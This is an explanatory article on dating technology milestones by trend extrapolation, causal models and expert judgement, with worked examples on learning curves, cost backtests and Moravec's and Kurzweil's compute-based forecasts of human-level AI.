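# Forecasting When Technology Milestones Arrive: Trend Extrapolation, Causal Models and the Evidence for a Date

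## How a forecast puts a date on a technology milestone

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, how widely it will spread, or when it will arrive. People have done it for more than a century, but according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became a structured discipline only after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. A committee led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote an early example, *Toward New Horizons*, for the Army Air Forces in 1945. The RAND Corporation began similar work for the Air Force a few years later, and private companies followed in the 1960s and 1970s.

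Some of these forecasts give a date for a milestone, an event defined precisely enough for other people to tell whether and when it has happened. A dated forecast also contains a measurable quantity, a threshold that the quantity must reach for the milestone to count as reached, and a rate at which the quantity is changing. Forecasters often leave some of this unstated, but a person who answers "about 2040" and would have rejected 2030 or 2100 must have at least a vague idea of how far off the milestone is and how fast the gap is closing.

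Small changes in how a milestone is defined can move its forecast date a long way. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though forecasters define it differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers then checked. The median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116, though many readers would take those for nearly the same event. Sarma and colleagues also separate the first existence of a capability from its wide use and from its effect on the economy. In American manufacturing, for example, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four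 decades after factories began to adopt it. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

### The crossing date

In an invented example, laboratory instruments build strands of DNA letter by letter, and the best one today can build 1,000 letters without an error. The milestone is the first living bacterium whose genome was built in a single run of such an instrument. Biologists think a million letters would be enough, so that is the threshold. The measured quantity is the length of the longest error-free strand, which has been doubling every four months.

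The doubling time, d, is the time a growing quantity takes to double. After one doubling time the length is twice today's, after two it is four times, and after n it is 2^n times. By a date T, (T − t0)/d doublings have gone by since today's date, t0, so that

level at T = present level × 2^((T − t0)/d).

The milestone arrives when this level equals the threshold. Set the two equal, divide by the present level, and take the logarithm to base 2, which is just the number of doublings that a given rise requires. The date comes out as

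T = t0 + d × log2(threshold / present level).

Going from a thousand letters to a million takes about ten doublings, since log2(1,000) is 9.97. That is 40 months if each doubling takes four months, or 70 if each takes seven. If the biologists were wrong and a working genome needs ten million letters, ten times their threshold, that adds log2(10), or 3.3 doublings, which take 13 more months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower.

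| Rise still needed | Doublings | Wait if d = 4 months | Wait if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 40 months | 70 months |
| 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 53 months | 93 months |

An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so it shifts the date more the further off the milestone is, while an error in the threshold changes the number of doublings by the same amount at any distance. In the example, using a doubling time of four months when seven is right puts the date 30 months too early. At the four-month pace, the threshold would have to be too low by a factor of about 180 to cause an error that large. Because only the ratio of the threshold to the present level enters the formula, an error in measuring today's level has the same effect as an error in the threshold.

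In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. It found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years, though later data point to a faster pace. METR calculated that a tenfold error in its measurements would shift the arrival of a given capability by only around two years, since a tenfold change is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months. But when it fitted the trend to data from 2024 and 2025 alone, its forecast date for models completing month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier, a larger shift than the tenfold error would cause. METR was fairly confident that the rate was between one and four doublings a year, and across that range a thousandfold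 rise would take between two and a half and ten years.

A rough threshold is acceptable only if the trend is also steep. The formula works for a falling quantity too, with the halving time in place of d. If a technology's cost halves every five years, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by almost 17 years.

All of this assumes that growth stays exponential. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, with growth that slows as it nears a ceiling. Suppose physics caps the DNA strands at 1.1 million letters and their length follows a logistic curve, the S-curve used in a standard technique called Fisher-Pry analysis. With the same four-month doubling at the start, reaching a million letters takes about 54 months instead of 40. If the cap is 900,000 letters, the strands never reach a million. At today's 1,000 letters, no forecaster could tell from the measurements which cap applies,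 or whether there is one. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of the literature on extending trends, notes that success depends on selecting a suitable curve. However, the data may give very little help with that selection when a forecast would be most useful.

### Trends, causes and judgement

The DNA forecaster has so far used trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it without modelling what produced the trend. The alternative is to use a causal model, which computes a forecast from the inputs and mechanisms thought to produce progress. The two methods can give the same date for years, but they give different dates when an input changes.

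Suppose the strands have been getting longer for two reasons: better chemistry, which alone would double their length every six months, and better proofreading enzymes, which alone would double it every twelve. Over a year, the chemistry multiplies the length by four and the enzymes multiply it by two. Together they multiply it by eight, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the chemistry then stalls, the doubling time in the causal model immediately rises to twelve months, and the wait grows from 40 months to 120. The extrapolated date doesn't change until enough new measurements have fallen below the old trend line for the forecaster to refit it.

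This responsiveness is the main attraction of causal models. The National Research Council held that the forecast from such a model matters less than how it responds to different inputs and assumptions. But the forecaster has to be right about the mechanism, and the same committee pointed out that nobody has a theory of socioeconomic change to build on. The textbook chapter *Forecasting data and methods* acknowledges that not understanding the system is a good reason to extrapolate. A fitted curve also reflects the effects of causes that no one has thought to list, which a causal model leaves out.

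Most real forecasts combine trend extrapolation with causal modelling. The textbook's example is a model that predicts electricity demand from current demand, the temperature, the hour and the day of the week. Mixing is harder to avoid in technology forecasts, because a causal model needs future values of its inputs, and forecasters usually get those by extending past trends. Many AI forecasts use effective compute, which is the amount of computation used multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. To get a date from it, the forecaster must extend the trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. Specialists classify such forecasts differently. Sarma and colleagues list biological anchors, a 2020 model that dates advanced AI by the computation needed to match a human brain, under compute-based models and treat trend extrapolation as a separate category. The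 AI safety textbook chapter *Forecasting* counts the same model as a projection of trends. Both descriptions are fair, since the model has a causal structure and extrapolated inputs.

A forecaster can also ask experts instead of using an explicit curve. The simplest form of expert judgement is one person's intuition, which depends heavily on the person. Groups bring balance, but a forceful member can sway the others, and people tend to converge when they discuss their views openly. RAND developed the Delphi method to address these problems. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons, the organisers circulate a summary, and the experts may revise their answers over several rounds. The median of the final answers is the group's forecast. Critics object that the push towards consensus can hide the most informative answers. It is also hard to keep judgement out of the other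 methods, as with the decision that a million letters would be enough.

Any of these methods can use either the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case itself, or the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases. In an example from LessWrong's *inside outside view*, a person who can do a fifth of a project each day expects to finish in five days. But she finished all her earlier projects just before the deadline, and this one is due in 30 days, so the outside view suggests she will take nearly 30. Psychologists have found that people rely too much on the inside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers treat their problems as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and so forecast too optimistically.

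Choosing which cases to compare is the difficult part of taking the outside view. A construction project can be compared with many finished ones, but for a technology without precedent the forecaster has to decide what it resembles, and different choices give different dates. The chapter *Forecasting* recommends averaging three to five similar cases. But its example, about how soon AI might become dangerous, groups language models with nuclear technology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and it is hard to say what an average of those three would measure.

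A forecaster can get outside-view evidence about any method that runs on data by backtesting it, which means running it on data up to some past date and checking the result against what followed. For AGI, a backtest can show how well someone could have predicted the next year's measurements, but it cannot show whether those measurements lead to the milestone, because there are no resolved cases to check against.

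### Probabilities in place of a single date

A prior is the set of probabilities that a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. Suppose a forecaster looks up twenty earlier "firsts" in biology that seemed about as far off as the artificial bacterium, and finds that four of them arrived within five years. She might start with a 20% probability that the bacterium will too. The other 80% covers every later date and the possibility that it never arrives.

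A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Four months later, the strand length has doubled on schedule. The forecaster thinks this had a 90% chance of happening if the milestone is less than five years away and a 60% chance if it is not, so the ratio is 1.5. Her odds that the milestone is less than five years away rise from 1:4 (20%) to 1.5:4 (about 27%). The change is small because the doubling was likely either way. A ratio of 16 would have raised the probability to 80%. If a forecaster's prior is spread over decades, she needs evidence with a large likelihood ratio to put most of the probability on one particular year.

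A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, according to the person who gives it. The waits in the table above run from 27 to 93 months, but that range is not yet a credible interval because nobody has said how probable each entry is. A second forecaster, who trusts the trend, gives each doubling time a probability of 50% and, independently, gives the thousandfold rise 60% and the other two rises 20% each. Waits of 27 and 93 months then have a probability of 10% each, and the remaining 80% lies between 40 and 70 months, which is her 80% credible interval. This interval assumes that the trend holds. If she adds a 15% chance that the trend breaks and the milestone never arrives, the interval no longer has an upper end, because more than a tenth of her probability lies beyond any date the formula can give.

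### Three questions for any dated forecast

A trend helps date a milestone only if the measured quantity bears on it. Even with a million correct letters of DNA, a bacterial cell might fail to start for reasons unrelated to length. In that case, a better curve for strand length would not improve the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues raise the same doubt about AI. They say the relation between benchmark scores and general intelligence is unclear, and becomes even less clear when developers train towards the benchmark or the test questions leak into the training data.

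Sometimes a milestone's definition sets the threshold exactly, as "a million letters without an error" would, but fewer people would care about the date of a milestone that narrow. Forecasting sites face the same trade-off between precision and interest when they write a question about AGI that a judge can settle. Sarma and colleagues think the narrower targets probably make those sites' dates earlier. Other thresholds are much less certain. Estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, for example, differ by orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude is about ten doublings, as many as the entire wait in the DNA example.

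Extrapolation is well founded while the causes of the trend persist. The standard example is Moore's law, the long and regular improvement of computer chips. The paper *better forecasts*, from the consultancy Technology Futures, gives online commerce in the 1990s as a counterexample. The spread of the internet made it expand rapidly, but the expected profits did not appear and it shrank. Every exponential trend in a physical or economic quantity ends eventually, so the existence of a limit is little evidence against a particular date. The limit matters if it takes effect before the trend reaches the milestone. If the money for DNA instruments runs out in five years, that invalidates a forecast of 70 months but not one of 40.

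## Cost and performance curves of past technologies

Forecasters have tested extrapolation most thoroughly on the costs of manufactured goods, because firms and governments have recorded those costs yearly for decades. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows how much cost histories differ, even among ways of making electricity. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity has generally become two or three times as expensive over its history. The price of a solar module fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013 (both in 2013 dollars), a factor of about 2,330. All three histories look natural in hindsight, but a forecaster needs to know how much of them she could have predicted from the early data.

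### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use the name "Moore's law" for any cost that falls exponentially with time:

cost after t years = present cost × e^(μt).

The drift, μ, is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost, and it is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. With a drift of −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves every seven years.

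Wright's law comes from a 1936 paper on aircraft by Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War. Here the cost depends on how much manufacturers have built so far:

unit cost = a × X^b,

where X is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the cost falls by the same share every time. That share, 1 − 2^b, is the learning rate. If b is −0.32, the learning rate is 20%, which is about what Wright found. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Later researchers stretched his law to cover whole industries, whose products change as the years go by.

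Under Moore's law, a forecaster who wants a cheaper product only has to wait. Under Wright's law, waiting does nothing unless someone keeps building. It is surprisingly hard to tell from data which of these is true, for a reason that Sahal noticed in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, so that X = X0 × e^(rt). Wright's law then becomes

cost = a × X0^b × e^(brt),

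which is Moore's law with a drift of μ = b × r. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated the three quantities separately for 51 products and found that the relation held well. For solar modules, b was −0.380, a learning rate of 23%, and cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year. Multiplying the two gives −0.121, which was also the drift that they measured directly from the prices.

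Moore's law and Wright's law give different dates once production stops growing at its old rate. Suppose the growth rate of cumulative solar production halves, and the milestone is a module at a quarter of today's price. Moore's law still gives 11.5 years, because the yearly rate of price decline it assumes hasn't changed, while Wright's law gives 23 years. If a subsidy made production grow faster than before, Wright's law would give the earlier date.

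Such cases are rare in the data because cumulative production is a running total, which stays smooth even when yearly production jumps around. In the records that Lafond and colleagues used, the standard deviation of growth on a log scale was 0.63 for magnesium production but only 0.21 for cumulative production. When cumulative production follows a smooth exponential curve, its effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of time.

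### Backtests on dozens of technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) backtested these laws on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, energy and computer hardware, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They repeated the test from every possible starting date in each record. Besides the two laws above, they tested a lagged version of Wright's law, Goddard's law that cost depends on yearly production through economies of scale, and two combinations of these laws.

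Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The erratic forecasts suggest that the extra parameter had been fitting noise. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

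Nagy and colleagues also used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. When they made the forecast, coal-fired electricity cost about 5 cents at the power plant. Solar would reach that price around 2022 in the central forecast and before 2020 at the bottom of the range, but at the top it would still not have reached it by 2030. Because these ranges show only the typical size of an error, larger errors would not have been surprising.

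The backtests also slightly overstate the advantage of Wright's law over Moore's. Lafond and colleagues found only a small advantage even when they gave Wright's law the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. They showed mathematically that Wright's law should clearly outperform Moore's only when the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a lot, which it seldom did in their data. The backtests therefore support extrapolating costs under ordinary conditions, but they provide little evidence about the unusual conditions in which a causal model would be most useful.

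### How the error grows

Nagy and colleagues fitted trend lines through each record, and their forecasts therefore started from the line even when the latest price was well above it. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y this year = y last year + μ + a random shock.

Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage of raw materials pushes the price 20% above the trend, the forecaster expects the usual rate of decline to resume from that higher price, without the price returning to the old trend.

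Two things can then go wrong with a forecast. New shocks will arrive each year, and if each has variance K², they contribute τK² over τ years. The forecaster has also estimated the drift by averaging m past yearly changes, so her estimate has variance K²/m. Using the wrong drift for τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

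A forecast ten years ahead has an expected squared error of K² × (10 + 20) if it is based on five yearly changes, and K² × (10 + 3) if it is based on 33. A longer record shrinks only the second term. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record.

Farmer and Lafond checked this formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To account for the gap, they let each year's shock partly carry over into the next and chose a carry-over parameter of 0.63 to match the errors. The corrected model fits well at nearly all horizons. However, when they estimated the carry-over from the individual price records, the average was only about 0.25, and the test rejected that value. Something other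 than persistent shocks may be enlarging the errors, and they say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

Farmer and Lafond also made forecasts from longer records, with up to 16 yearly changes, and the errors fell roughly as they should if each technology's drift stays constant. This is fairly good evidence that cost trends are stable for a decade or two. The data contained several clear structural breaks, where a trend suddenly changed. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, so the measured errors include their effects, but the breaks were too small or too rare to ruin the forecasts. Over longer periods, drift seems to change. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long spans, and conclude that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over short ones.

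The selection of technologies makes these results look better than a forecaster should expect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. This was reasonable for a study of progress, but they chose which to drop using the complete records. Someone forecasting nuclear costs in the 1960s couldn't have known that nuclear power would be excluded. The database also comes largely from published studies of falling costs, as Lafond and colleagues acknowledge. The backtests therefore measure how accurately one can forecast technologies that keep improving, and someone forecasting a young technology also has to estimate the probability that it won't keep improving.

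### From an error in cost to an error in years

Suppose a forecaster in 2013 wants to know when solar modules will cost a third of their current price, or about $0.27 per watt. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the logarithm of the solar price, with a drift of −0.10 per year and a typical shock of K = 0.15. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so at that drift the price should reach the threshold in 11 years, in 2024.

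With the carry-over correction, the standard error 11 years ahead is 0.77 in the logarithm of the price, so the forecast price could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 2.2. Dividing this error by the yearly drift of 0.10 converts it into an error of 7.7 years.

The actual range is lopsided because uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon. The same model gives a 16% probability that the price is below the threshold in 2019, 50% in 2024, and 84% in about 2037. The price could dip below the threshold and rise again, so the first crossing would come somewhat earlier. The central 68% interval is 18 years wide, even though the forecaster has a third of a century of data, a method with a good record and a threshold she knows exactly.

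Rapid progress narrows the range less than one might expect, because the technologies that improve fastest also have the largest shocks. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates, and its last column divides the typical shock by the drift to give the shock in years of normal progress.

| Technology | Drift per year | Typical shock | Halving time | Shock in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
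| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 0.8 years | 1.0 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1.4 years | 0.5 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 1.5 years | 0.8 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 7 years | 1.5 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 35 years | 4 |

Memory chip prices fell more than four times as fast as solar module prices, but a forecast date equally far in the future would be only about twice as precise for memory chips as for solar modules. A fast trend helps mainly because it reaches most thresholds soon. The price of a memory chip falls to a third of its starting level in two and a half years, before many shocks accumulate.

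Some researchers have forecast dates directly instead of deriving them from costs. Tsai and colleagues looked for extrapolation studies that had tested their forecasts on held-out data, and only 25 of 5,498 search results met all their criteria. In one of the 25, Cho and Anderson (2017) fitted a regression to 27 battle tanks from 1941 to 1978 and used it to predict when 11 later tanks would appear, given each one's gun, horsepower, weight and crew. The average error was an impressive 3.3 years. However, the regression would also produce a date for a tank that no army ever built, and this test could not detect such errors because it included only tanks that did appear.

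No single method did best across the 25 studies. Gompertz curves, a type of S-curve, did best on fuel-cell patents, while a standard time-series method beat an S-curve on laser patents. In several studies, the most accurate model was one the researchers had just developed, which is a reason to wait for independent tests before relying on it.

### What makes costs fall

If production causes costs to fall, governments can bring a milestone forward by buying more of a product. Many energy policies rely on this assumption, but the correlation between production and cost behind Wright's law could also arise because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

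Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the problem with a model from the economist William Nordhaus. In a hypothetical example of the model, costs fall by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production. Sales would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds another 1% to sales, so production grows by 10% a year. Plotting the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative production then gives a slope of −0.05/0.10, or −0.5. By the formula above, that slope implies a learning rate of 29%, even though none of the fall in costs came from production experience.

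In peacetime data, a regression that includes both cumulative production and time usually can't show which one matters, because the two rise together too closely.

Orders for American war production between 1940 and 1945 depended on the fighting and hardly at all on price. A War Department board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose steeply and then fell, instead of growing exponentially. Ford began building its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September, but output had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell throughout, which fits the idea that cumulative production matters more than the current pace.

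Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected three datasets and regressed the monthly change in log cost on the change in log cumulative production, with a constant term for steady progress independent of production.

| Wartime data | Number of series | Average monthly fall in cost | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 6.6% | 33% |
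| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.8% | 60% |
| Indices of contract prices | 10 (7 in the main regression) | 0.8% | 54% |

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) conclude that production experience and the time trend were responsible for roughly equal shares of the fall, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in *The Journal of Economic History*. The evidence is strongest for hours of labour, where the effect of experience held up in almost every check. In the contract prices, the effect disappeared when they allowed each category of goods its own time trend, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of the original size. They also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war, but they judge that no plausible guess would raise the time trend's share above about 70%.

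"Time trend" is only a label for whatever lowered costs at a steady rate, which may include research that the data do not record. The effect of experience is also hard to interpret. Other historians and economists have attributed much of the wartime improvement in shipbuilding to new machinery. At the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber, productivity stopped rising when production slowed, unlike at Ford. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), cumulative production might simply indicate how much profit firms can make, which determines how hard they try to improve.

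Even a rough split between production and time is useful for dating a milestone. For the solar module that has to reach a quarter of its price while the growth of production halves, Moore's law gave 11.5 years and Wright's law gave 23. If half of the decline comes from production and half from time, the answer is about 15 years. But the evidence from wartime factories may not apply to solar panels, because most wartime plants mass-produced fixed designs, whereas solar modules have gone through many generations.

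Another way to study the causes is to divide the total cost into parts and follow each one. Farmer and Lafond describe this approach for coal-fired electricity. Building the plants accounts for about 40% of the cost, and construction became cheaper until around 1980, then more expensive. Fuel accounts for about another 40%, and coal has shown no long-term fall in price. A typical plant converts about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, so even an extraordinary improvement to two thirds would only halve the fuel cost. A forecaster who extended the total cost curve in the 1970s would eventually have predicted electricity cheaper than the coal needed to make it, because the total curve doesn't show the limit set by fuel costs.

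Wright's law also requires the forecaster to decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, found that equally defensible choices led to materially different cost projections, even with the same learning rate. Suppose a new type of equipment has one gigawatt installed, in an industry with 100 gigawatts of older types, and the learning rate is 20%. If only the new type's production counts, the next gigawatt doubles the total and cuts the new type's cost by 20%. If the production of all types counts, the same gigawatt adds 1% to the total and cuts the cost by about 0.3%. The forecaster has to make this choice early, when there is little data and the choice affects the date most.

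### Cost curves compared with expert judgement

Experts have made large errors in both directions when forecasting energy costs. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many published projections for solar power and batteries remain too pessimistic. At solar's rate of cost decline, a threefold error shifts the forecast date of a milestone by 11 years. For nuclear power, the error can't be converted into years, because costs were rising and the trend gave no date for reaching a threshold below the current price.

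In 2021, Meng and colleagues directly compared expert forecasts with projections from cost curves. They applied Moore's and Wright's laws to six energy technologies: nuclear electricity, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolysis cell. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* summarises their finding that the cost-curve projections outperformed the expert forecasts. The sample is small and comes from one sector, but the finding agrees with the larger backtests and gives forecasters good reason to start with a cost curve when one exists.

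New technologies often have too little production to fit a learning curve. For these, the geothermal study recommends a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation has to be customised, rather than to estimate prices. They then used the record of similar technologies to convert those ratings into learning rates. When they tested the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by between 83% and 100%. Using experts for the ratings and the historical record for the learning rates is sensible, but the test is weaker than it sounds. Anyone who rates the complexity of a solar panel today probably knows how cheap solar panels have become, and wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones.

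### Milestones that a cost curve cannot date

A learning curve describes how costs change after the first unit is built. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses Wright's law to estimate how the cost of fusion plants might fall as manufacturers make more of the same magnets, power equipment and buildings. At a learning rate of 20%, the hundredth plant would cost 23% as much as the first. That figure is useful to an investor, but the formula has no term for when the first plant will work, so even an exact learning rate would not help predict whether that will happen in 2035 or 2075.

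The same difficulty arises for technologies with excellent price records if nobody knows the threshold. The solar dates above were for a module price, which is easy to define. A more interesting milestone is the year solar becomes the cheapest source of electricity around the clock. Farmer and Lafond point out that the full cost of solar power also depends on installation, sunshine, interest rates and, as its share grows, storage. Suppose a forecaster in 2013 knows only that module prices must fall to somewhere between a third and a thirtieth of their current level. On the same trend, prices would reach those thresholds in 2024 and 2047. The 23-year gap is three times the standard error of the price forecast at 11 years. More price data would not narrow it, so the forecaster needs evidence about storage and power grids. Forecasters who date human-level AI from the falling price of computing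 power face the same problem, because they can't learn from price records how much computation a mind requires.

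## Moravec and Kurzweil: human-level AI dated from computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, each estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs. Each used his estimate as the threshold for human-level AI and extended the trend in computing power per dollar until it reached that threshold.

### From the retina to the brain

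Moravec began with the retina because biologists understand it well and engineers have written vision programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, set out the calculation. A human retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it updates them about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to work out one such signal, so matching the retina takes

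1,000,000 signals × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10^14.

Ten years earlier, Moravec had estimated 10^13. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained that he had first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain gets as much useful computation out of its tissue as the retina does, and nobody knew whether that was true. The estimate is also for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and simulating every neuron would take more computing power.

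Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain's true speed were 10^16 instructions per second, Kasparov's efficiency would have to be about 1/3,000, which would have sounded plausible too.

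Moravec also needed a trend and a price to turn the estimate into a date, which he put in the 2020s. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. In 1998 an AI program typically had 5 × 10^8 instructions per second available, so reaching 10^14 would take 17.6 doublings. These would end around 2016 if each took 12 months, 2024 if each took 18 months and 2033 if each took two years.

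That date is for a computer costing about $1,000. He expected the largest supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what millions of people could already do. The history of AI supported this doubt. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second because AI researchers bought cheaper and cheaper machines.

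Moravec believed that a shortage of computing power had held AI back, since better hardware had repeatedly brought new abilities. A million instructions per second were enough to follow a white line, ten million to track more complex shapes and a hundred million to follow a road. He therefore expected machines to acquire the remaining human skills as computing power grew. Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, described four generations of robots, each lasting a decade, with the mental abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. He scheduled them by comparing animal brains with the expected growth in computing power. The first was due by 2010, which puts the fourth at about 2040. A description of his book *Robot* (1999) gives the same date for human-level machines.

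### Did Moravec predict strong AI for 2010?

The best-known criticism of this forecast attributes an earlier date to Moravec. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, imagines a conversation with Moravec in 1988. The invented Moravec predicts that strong AI, meaning machines with general human-level intelligence, will arrive in "2010 or thereabouts".

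Several readers objected in the comments. The AI researcher Paul Christiano traced the date to a sentence in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which Moravec expected 10^13 operations per second from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The two dates are consistent, since a ten-thousandfold fall in price takes 13.3 halvings, or 20 years at 18 months each. Christiano took the book to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to a comment citing the book's phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years". Skimming the book, he found a forecast of human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer by about 2028, and of machines that surpass people in every important way within 50 years. The essayist gwern added that in the 1998 paper Moravec treated cheap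 hardware as a prerequisite and did not commit to how long the research would take after that.

Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his forecast between 1988 and 1998, after watching ten years go by. This answers gwern but not Christiano or Kokotajlo, who were discussing the 1988 book. Other evidence favours the later dates. A 1988 Kirkus review quoted the book's opening, in which Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. In his 1998 preface, Moravec recalled that *Mind Children* had put humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers forty years away.

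Moravec gave 2010 as the date for one kind of hardware, and Yudkowsky was wrong to present it as his date for strong AI. The mistake only partly weakens Yudkowsky's criticism, because Moravec's 1988 forecast put human-level performance at about the same time as affordable hardware and allowed almost no time for working out how to program it. Moravec had also made more aggressive forecasts before. In 1978 he wrote that a crash programme costing billions of dollars might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years, and he later forecast human competence in multimillion-dollar computers within twenty.

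### Kurzweil's $1,000 computer

Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed that the brain has 10^11 neurons, that each has about 1,000 connections, and that each connection makes 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

This figure is 200 times Moravec's later estimate and 2,000 times his earlier one. In 2005 Kurzweil used 10^16 for a simulation of what each region of the brain does. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he gave 10^19 for one that includes the details of every neuron and connection.

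His trend also differed from Moravec's. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time itself had been shrinking. It was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966, and one year by 2001. He fitted a curve in which the growth rate grows exponentially:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

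For 2000 the formula gives 2.5 × 10^9. It reaches 10^16 in 2023 and 2 × 10^16 before the end of that year, so Kurzweil could halve his estimate of the brain's computing power and keep his date. An estimate of 10^19 would move the date only to about 2031. Kurzweil himself pointed out that errors of orders of magnitude shift the forecast by relatively few years. With a doubling time of two years, though, going from 10^16 to 10^19 would take 20 years.

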